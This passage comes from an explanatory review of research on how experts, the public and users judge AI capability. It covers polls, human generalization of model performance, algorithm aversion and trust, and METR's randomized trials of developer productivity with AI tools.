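The experts probably rate AI much lower on elections than on medicine because they expect people to use its abilities to mislead voters, not because they think it is almost useless at anything to do with elections. Their answers therefore probably don't measure perceived capability. The gap between experts and the public nearly disappears for elections because both groups expect harm.

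Wiblin discussed Pew's surveys with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, in an interview recorded in September 2025. According to the interview's summary, the public fears that AI will weaken core human abilities and that nobody can really control it. People could have these fears without thinking AI is very accurate, but they must at least think it is powerful enough to change how others think and behave.

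More recent polls show how little such feelings reveal about perceived capability. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier the figures had been 50% and 10%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Meanwhile, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who had used a large language model in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. The models had also become far more capable. All this experience probably changed what people thought AI could do without changing their answers about concern and excitement, though it is possible that their views of its capability hardly changed.

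### Forecasts of particular abilities

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a better source for beliefs about what AI will be able to do. It asks experts and the public to predict specific milestones and how widely people will use AI. Stanford HAI compared the two groups across 68 forecasts and found that experts consistently expected faster progress. On questions about capability, the public's view matched the experts' in 9% of cases, and when the two differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

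The public expected more of AI than the experts did in a substantial minority of their disagreements about capability.

These results measure how much the public's expectations differ from experts'. The public's slower forecasts will be even less accurate than the experts' if experts are too cautious, but may be more accurate if experts are too optimistic. Researchers can check how accurate experts' past forecasts were to help judge which is more likely.

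Experts and the public can also disagree about AI but agree about what the world will look like in 2030. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey from spring 2026. It included economists, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). About 80% of each group thought life would still look "a lot like" it did in 2026 by the end of 2030.

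That is hard to reconcile with an economy growing by 17% a year, and it doesn't fit easily with the 5.4% implied by the typical US adult's answers either. Part of the explanation may be that "a lot like" is vague. Someone could expect AI to discover an important drug by 2030 and also expect that hospitals will still be testing it. The agreement among AI experts also suggests that Anthropic's staff aren't typical of people who work on AI, although the two surveys' questions were too different to show how far apart the groups are.

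### What people think happens inside a chatbot

People's expectations of AI depend partly on how they think it works. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025, and over half said they had a good understanding of what AI is, according to Stanford HAI. A close look at how a few people use a chatbot suggests that such self-ratings may not be reliable.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Each student researched the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip to a nearby city while thinking aloud. The researchers then asked the students why they thought Copilot had chosen particular information and websites.

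Nearly all the students had their own method for writing prompts (the instructions they typed), and the methods often contradicted each other. Some included as much detail as possible because they believed this would produce a detailed answer. Others broke the task into short questions because they thought Copilot would miss details in a long one. Some wrote to it as they would to a person, expecting it to respond like one. They learned these methods mostly by trial and error, and partly from friends and social media. None mentioned using guidance from the companies that make the systems.

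The students also thought that rewording a question would change the answer, but many believed that repeating the exact question later would produce the same answer if Copilot's sources hadn't changed. *Humanity's First Exam* supports the belief about wording, since it found that small changes to a question could turn a right answer into a wrong one. It also found that models got some questions right on one run and wrong on the next, so unchanged sources don't guarantee the same answer. Those models couldn't search the web, so the result doesn't show how often Copilot would change its answer.

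When Copilot didn't give the students what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own prompts. This could protect the system's reputation, because users who blame their prompts have no reason to lower their opinion of what the system can do, even when the system caused the problem. Sometimes these users are right, since better instructions often produce better answers.

Whether chatbots look up their answers is a difficult question to ask in a poll because the correct answer depends on the product. A language model working alone generates its answer from patterns it learned in training and doesn't retrieve it from a database. Copilot and many other products can also search the web, and the model then writes an answer based on the pages it finds, so "it looks things up" is partly right for them. A pollster who asks about "chatbots" in general would mark some people wrong for accurately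 describing the product they use.

Links to sources made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy to the students, who often didn't feel the need to open them. A link shows where a claim may have come from, but the model can still misread the page or leave out something important. Students who did check an answer often went to the same sources that Copilot had used. Checking those sources can catch a misquotation, but not an error in the source itself.

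Seymour and colleagues' study helps identify what people may believe about AI, but it can't show how common those beliefs are. Its 20 participants, 17 of them women, were all students at one university who had used conversational AI before. Several said they had used Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in early 2024, so some of the interviews may have taken place well before the study appeared.

### Differences between countries

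People in some countries expect much more from AI than people in others. Stanford HAI reports that 56% of people in the Ipsos survey, and 78% of those in China, believed AI would reduce the time they need to get things done. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Only 33% of Americans thought AI would make their jobs better, compared with 40% across all the countries.

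Experience with AI may explain some of this. In a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in it was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. But people who trust AI may be more willing to use it, so the figures don't show that using it increased their trust.

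The samples also differ. Online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people, and Stanford HAI names Nigeria as a country where this may exaggerate AI use. Data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with more AI use in richer countries. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but that doesn't correct for everything that makes online respondents unusual. A more reliable comparison would show people in several countries the same tasks and ask how often AI would get them right.

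### Light and heavy users

In Anthropic's late-2025 survey, 54% of Americans who used AI every day at work were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI. Anthropic suggests that frequent users may have learned to combine AI with their own skills, or may have seen its limits. Only the second explanation implies that frequent users have a lower opinion of what AI can do. Early adopters may also have been more optimistic from the start.

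Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users about capability more directly in a survey it launched in April 2026 as part of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI. The Decoder reports that half of the respondents said AI could already handle half of their work. The average US worker expected AI to cover only 28% of their working time by 2030. But people whose work suits AI are more likely to use Claude in the first place. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from those left out. Because of it, we can't tell from this difference how much using Claude raises a person's opinion of AI.

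The users also said that AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's measure of observed AI use in their occupations would suggest. They may have been right, because people often don't use AI for everything it can do. To find out, researchers would have to give an AI system a sample of each person's tasks and have someone grade the results.

Expectations for the next 12 months were very similar across occupations and levels of experience. A software engineer and a construction manager gave very different estimates of how much of their work AI could already do, but expected it to take on roughly the same additional share within a year. More experience with AI therefore didn't seem to make people expect faster progress, at least over one year and among people who already used Claude. If the same is true over longer periods, the difference between Anthropic's staff and the public may come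 more from what the staff see inside the company, or from who chooses to work there, than from how often they use AI.

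## How do people infer what an AI can do from using it?

Nobody can try an AI system on every task, so people try it on a few and guess about the rest. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a university physics problem may assume it can also do school arithmetic, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term *human generalization function* for the rule by which people infer, from one answer an AI gave, how it will do on other questions.

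Suppose a person's prior belief is that an AI has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism. They then see the AI answer a question about chemistry. Their updated belief might be 70% if that answer was right, or 40% if it was wrong. If the chemistry question had been about a television comedy instead, they would probably have stayed at 60%.

People use these beliefs to decide which questions to give the AI, and Vafa and colleagues build that choice into their measure of performance:

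performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here f is the AI model and x is a question. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is that question's share of everything people ask the model. These shares depend on what people believe about the model. The formula for a benchmark score is almost the same, except that its shares are fixed in advance and identical for every model.

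### How a better model can get a worse score

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A can answer only arithmetic questions. Model B can answer arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The table adds invented numbers based on 100 questions of each kind.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
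| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| Score on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All three kinds |
| Score on those questions | 100% | 67% |

Model B can do everything Model A can and more, but it scores 33 points lower in use. Its user saw it solve advanced calculus and reasonably assumed it could handle easier calculus.

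Whether B's user is worse off than A's depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. B gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while A gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does twice as much harm, B's wrong answers cancel the entire benefit of its right ones. A user who knew where B fails would get 200 right answers and no wrong ones, so the loss comes entirely from a mistaken belief about the model.

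### What 18,972 judgements showed

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues took 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Online participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name a specific model.

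Most people didn't change their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. The resulting 18,972 examples overrepresent cases where people generalize.

People's reactions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could pick out the first about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted that people would change their beliefs after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

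The researchers then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the answers of eight real models. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people are confident about the questions a model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. They calculated this score for users with different levels of caution. A user who needs to be 50% sure before relying on the AI weighs the harm of a wrong answer equally with the benefit of a right one, while a user who needs to be 99% sure gives the harm 99 times as much weight.

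| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model | GPT-4's rank among eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 | 1st |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 1st |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 | Joint 5th |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 | 8th |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that when errors have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. When people see a strong model answer some questions well, they become more confident that it can answer others, including some that it gets wrong.

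The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% level, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, and the scores are estimates from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The study also didn't include anyone handing work to a model.

The score also improves little when a model makes fewer mistakes. At the 99% level, it depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions the model gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. For example, if a strong model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and people trust 63% of those answers, they will trust 126 wrong answers. If a weak model gets 500 wrong and people trust 61% of those, they will trust 305. The strong model would score lower but do much less damage. The study therefore shows that people find it slightly harder to anticipate a stronger model's mistakes, but not that they would be safer with a weaker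 model.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Vafa and colleagues also expected people to generalize differently as they got to know AI better, so the survey may not describe how people reason about AI now.

### Why human ability is a poor guide

People who have a hard skill usually have the easier ones too. A student who can do multivariable calculus has almost certainly learned single-variable calculus, because one builds on the other. Language models don't learn in that order, and their performance can depend on details that wouldn't matter to a person. *Large Language Models* (2024) describes models that could write a program when list numbering started at 0, as is usual in programming, but failed when it started at 1.

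In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked people to predict human and AI answers to chemistry and logic questions without telling them which were which. People's predictions were more accurate for humans. Since they couldn't tell the two apart, they must have used the same rule for both, and the rule fitted human abilities better.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used 414 school mathematics problems to test whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems that people do. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder than the others for ChatGPT. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on those problems. The effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results, so they made some allowance for the difference between ChatGPT and people, but not enough.

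Participants lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. This would make sense for a human, since failing an easy problem is a sign of low ability. But how hard a problem was for people was no guide to what ChatGPT's success or failure on it meant about its ability.

The same habit can lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for two kinds of problem. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. After 60 choices with feedback, each participant chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The expected numbers of correct answers were:

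- 14.4 out of 20 with the human on easy problems and the AI on hard ones
- 13.2 with the AI on everything
- 10.1 with the human on everything.

When the AI had a name and a chatty, humanlike style, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". A humanlike design therefore seems to encourage people to expect humanlike abilities, although each version had fewer than 60 participants.

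People may make a similar mistake about an AI's decisions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a person, and their predictions were closer to the choices people make than to GPT-4o's actual choices.

None of these experiments used a 2026 model, but *Humanity's First Exam* found the same mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. Overlooking it probably does less harm now, though. The best models got nearly all of the exam's questions right on a single try, so someone who infers that a model can count because it can do advanced mathematics will usually be right. The remaining failures matter most to people who use AI where a rare mistake has serious consequences and who don't check its answers.

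### What errors do to trust

Long before chatbots, psychologists noticed that people could react badly to a computer's mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarizes the best-known experiments, by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This is called *algorithm aversion*. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

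The two findings are compatible because they apply in different conditions. Appreciation is more common when the task has an objective answer and people haven't yet seen the algorithm make mistakes. Aversion is more common after people have seen the algorithm make mistakes, on tasks that seem to need human judgement, and when the stakes are high. In a 2023 experiment cited by Qi and Wang, about 71% of participants chose an algorithm for less serious decisions and about 51% for more serious ones.

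Seeing an AI's mistakes doesn't always turn appreciation into aversion. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate another player's score. Without feedback, people thought an AI had scored 3 points more than they themselves had, and that another person had scored 0.8 points more. Other participants saw the true score after every set. This feedback removed most of the overestimate, but even after 16 sets, they rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

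Other evidence suggests that people change their beliefs about AI too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, so they knew how accurate it was on each task. People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence.

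Suppose a person has seen an AI succeed eight times and fail twice, so they expect it to succeed 80% of the time. If it fails again, it has succeeded eight times out of 11, and their estimate should fall to about 73%. Someone who adjusts by half as much would lower their estimate to about 76%.

This can be consistent with algorithm aversion, despite the apparent conflict, because Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs in percentages, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured choices. A small change in belief can reverse a choice if the options are close. If the person in the example thinks their own accuracy is 78%, lowering their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 80% to 76% is enough to make them stop using it.

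Participants' beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, before seeing how it did. By contrast, Vafa and colleagues found that most people didn't generalize between random pairs of questions. People may learn little about an unrelated task from a single answer but form a general impression of the system from a series of answers. Some participants may also simply have been more optimistic about AI on every task.

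What people are told about a model beforehand also affects how they rate it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six models, but told some of them that it was a stronger or weaker one. Some people who used GPT-3.5, for instance, thought it was GPT-5. After three tasks, people given an inflated description had lowered their ratings and those given an unflattering one had raised theirs, but a gap remained. The quality of the work depended on the real model, not the description. The study covered only three tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would disappear after months of use.

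The kind of mistake an AI makes also affects how capable people think it is. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some answers were on the right subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were off-topic, such as advice about baby food. The off-topic answers reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's performance 80% more than the on-topic ones, although most of the chatbot's answers were very good. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen off-topic answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

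An AI system's early mistake can have a lasting effect if it leads someone to stop using the system, because they then see no further answers that could change their mind. Qi and Wang describe a related problem in which people often learn whether an AI's advice was right only if they follow it. People who keep using a system eventually correct some of their mistaken beliefs about it, but someone who gave up on ChatGPT in 2024 may still be judging it by the 2024 version.

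*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) helps explain why users may see more mistakes than they expect. It compares an AI with uneven capability to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, with longer spans being more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across the bridge is on long spans and only 20% is on short ones, so the average span a person experiences while crossing is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that gives equal weight to every gap in a model's knowledge will underestimate how often users encounter the large ones. This is theory, and it wouldn't apply to a benchmark whose questions matched what users ask.

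### Old models, free models and different kinds of work

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, argued on X that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different versions of it. Many had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by it. He added that even the best models had improved most at programming, mathematics and research, so people who used them for advice or everyday writing would notice less progress. Those who paid for the best models and used them for technical work were the most impressed.

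Karpathy thinks progress is uneven because AI companies can train models more easily on tasks where a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. A program can test whether code works, but there is no simple test for whether an essay is good. In an earlier post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy said such training needs tasks that a model can restart and attempt efficiently, and that can be scored automatically. He also thinks companies put more effort into technical work because business customers pay more for it.

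Results from *Humanity's First Exam* fit this fairly well, since models did much better on mathematical and rule-following questions than on questions about images. But automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, because models still make mistakes on questions like how many mugs are in an image, which a computer can easily check once someone has counted them. Companies' priorities or the way models process images may also matter.

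Karpathy was right that people can be using an old model without knowing it. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode, which many people might expect to be the most advanced version, ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, two years before Karpathy's post.

Most people don't pay for AI. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that in December 2026 ChatGPT had over 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every 12 users. Including business users, the number of subscribers had risen about 70% since February, from about 59 million. That February total adds the over 9 million business users reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* to an earlier figure of 50 million, which left out business plans.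 In the United States, only 3% of households paid for AI for personal use, according to Bisaha (2026), in *A handful of American households pay for AI*.

Some free users can use newer models, however. New England Public Media (2026) reported that in June 2026 they could send ChatGPT's default model 10 messages every five hours before being switched to a weaker one. Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the limit on text chats on August 10, made GPT-5.6 Luna the default and gave free users a "Think" button for harder questions. This weakens Karpathy's point about free access, at least for people who have used ChatGPT since then.

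Models still differ in how often they make mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Luna, a later model that shares the Luna name, made at least six times as many mistakes on single tries as any of the five best models. Someone who uses only a model like GPT-6 Luna could reasonably have a lower opinion of AI than someone who uses one of the best.

### Does exposure explain the disagreement?

People with better access also tend to use AI for different things. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,021 US adults. Among employed AI users, 38% of those on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer provided one. A paying user may think highly of AI because of the model, the kind of work they use it for, or both.

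People who use AI more tend to rate it more highly. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most people who didn't use generative AI had a negative opinion of its capabilities, while both casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. This may be a selection effect. Only 6.5% of the participants were non-users, and the proficient users rated their own proficiency.

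Experience with AI may also help people get better results from it. Axios' *The three realities of AI* cites a March 2026 Anthropic report which found that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. A beginner and an expert could therefore form different opinions of the same model that accurately reflect their own results.

A randomized trial gives better evidence of what exposure does, and its result suggests that more use doesn't always raise people's opinion of AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had beginners do laboratory work either with language models or with only the internet. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

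The models often gave the first group wrong DNA sequences and materials, so these participants had good reason to lower their opinion of the models. The trial used mid-2025 models and covered only their help with one kind of work, so its result may not apply to programmers using late-2026 models. But it does show that people without access can overestimate AI, whereas Karpathy's argument is about people who underestimate it.

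The comparison between Anthropic's staff and the US public only partly supports Karpathy's argument. The staff use some of the best models every day, but they largely agreed with the public about which tasks AI can do now. They did report saving much more time, which fits his argument, since programmers may gain more from AI than other people.

A better model might also not change the minds of the "resisters" Axios describes, who understand AI and think they know where it is heading but want no part of it.

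Exposure therefore probably explains part of the disagreement, especially between people who use AI agents for programming and people who ask a chatbot occasional questions. To find out how much, researchers could randomly assign people to use a free or a top model for several months, then ask both groups to predict how well the same model would do on the same tasks. Any remaining differences between programmers and other users within each group would have to come from something other than the model they used.

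### What misjudging a tool could cost

Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to work out what happens when workers misjudge AI. It is a theory, and they didn't test it on real workers. In the model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends some time checking and correcting the result. More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The number of successful projects is:

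successes = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

A worker has total time C and spends t₀ setting up each project and t checking it. The AI's size or power is s, and α measures how well that power turns into success on this kind of work. Without any checking, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). Workers know s but have to guess α, and they choose t based on that guess.

The table shows this calculation for a worker who has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. The numbers are invented, and the AI's true success rate is 30% wherever the worker uses it.

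| What the worker believes | Hours of checking per project | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 1.15 | 47 | 31.8 |
| AI succeeds 10% of the time | 0.99 | 50 | 37.2 |
| AI succeeds 30% of the time (correct) | 0.60 | 63 | 38.5 |
| AI succeeds 50% of the time | 0 | 100 | 30.0 |

A worker who underestimates the AI by 20 points completes 1.3 fewer projects successfully, while one who overestimates it by 20 points completes 8.5 fewer. The overconfident worker stops checking the AI's work and does worse than with no AI.

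The "scaling paradox" is that a more capable AI can make this worker's results worse. Suppose the AI's true success rate is only 20%, and the worker overestimates α by the same factor as before. They believe the rate is 35%, so they still do some checking, and about 34 projects succeed. When the AI improves to 30%, they stop checking and only 30 succeed. Workers who underestimate the AI get better results as it improves, though their results improve more slowly than they could.

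The paradox disappears once the AI is good enough that checking its work is no longer worth the time. With these numbers, that happens at a success rate of 50%, which seems far too low for most real work. The threshold is this low because the model counts a failed project as worth nothing, when a wrong diagnosis or a false legal citation can do serious harm. If the model included that harm, workers would need to keep checking a much better AI, and overestimating it could remain harmful for longer.

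Qi and Wang also consider a company that pays for the AI each time a worker uses it. The company would prefer workers to do fewer projects and check them more carefully than they would choose to, so it can sometimes make more profit if they slightly underestimate the AI. Correcting their beliefs would help them complete more projects but could reduce the company's profit.

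## Can users tell how much AI helps them?

People decide when to use AI at work based partly on *self-estimates*, their own judgements of how much it changes the time, effort or quality of their work. Self-estimates are hard to get right because users have to compare two situations but see only one. Someone who writes a report with AI in three hours has to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

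Researchers can use a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, to measure how much AI helps. If a coin toss decides which tasks a worker may use AI for, the two sets of tasks should be about equally hard on average, so a large difference in completion time is probably due to AI.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 software developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they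 were free to choose any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI available, and then estimated how much AI had changed their working time. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and paid them more for more accurate predictions of the result.

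| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the work | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

In their final estimate, the developers thought AI had reduced their task time by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase, a gap of 39 percentage points. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it by their estimate and 119 minutes by the measured effect.

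The tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the raw average time for them was 34% longer. The researchers corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast without AI, and AI is 1 if they could use it and 0 if they couldn't. The term ε covers everything else that affects the time. β compares tasks with the same forecast, and a value of 0.174 corresponds to 19% more time, because e^0.174 is 1.19.

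The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few developers. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, is 2% to 39% more time. Even if AI slowed the developers by only 2%, their belief that it saved them 20% of their time would be off by 22 points, so the evidence that they misjudged AI is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

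The developers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also recorded their own working times, and where METR could check these against screen recordings, the two gave almost the same slowdown (24% and 25%). They probably misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

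### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had more experience with. The projects were also large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code. AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge about them, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older software depends on it. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.

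The fifth cause was over-optimism. Developers didn't have to use AI, but they thought it was helping, so they probably used it on tasks they would have finished sooner without it.

The evidence for each cause is weaker than the main result because it comes from comparing small groups of tasks. The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including outdated models and developers secretly using AI when it wasn't allowed. Ten others remained unclear, including a lack of practice with Cursor. The only developer thought to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to work about 25% faster with AI, but a second developer later told METR that they had over 100 hours. Including that person brought the estimated speedup for experienced users down to roughly zero.

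Fortune presented the trial as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient, but these developers were an unusual group. A programmer starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot from the same tools.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as AI agents for programming were becoming common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

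Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to these tasks. METR still thinks the developers' true gains were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most (METR, 2026). Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

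Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer leaves those three out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%.

Developers who refuse to work without AI, though, are relying on their own estimates of how much it helps, and the developers in the first trial also expected AI to help when it slowed them down. METR's argument is still plausible because those developers had some idea of where AI was more useful. They said it helped less on familiar work, and the measured slowdown was larger there. The tasks that developers held back from the second trial were therefore probably ones where AI saved more time than average, even if it saved less than they thought.

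*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup and warned against treating the estimate as a best guess.

The slowdown is therefore best read as a result about early 2025. AI agents have also made working time harder to measure, because a developer can start an agent on one task and do something else while it runs.

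In November 2026 METR piloted a study design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants spent eight hours making the same AI training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

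### Three times faster, but not three times as useful

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

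Both answers could be accurate, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with a programmer who works eight hours a day, half on writing documents and half on changing code. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so a day produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI, each takes one hour, so a day produces four of each. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), so an increase in one is worth less without an increase in the other.

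| Question about AI's effect | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the programmer do the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| How much more valuable is a day's work now? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 times |
| How much longer would the new day's work take without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

The programmer can truthfully claim to be three times as fast even though the value of their work has only slightly more than doubled. The survey's median answers are similar, so the difference between 3 and 2 isn't by itself a sign that anyone was wrong.

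*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering, with the gain in value falling between the two time savings. The ordering holds for people who divide their time in the most valuable way and know how much AI speeds up each task. If they misjudge the speedup, they may spend time on the wrong tasks and gain less than calculated.

The gap between speed and value can become very large when people do a task only because it takes so little effort with AI. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might ask AI to build an interactive display of their data, which would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

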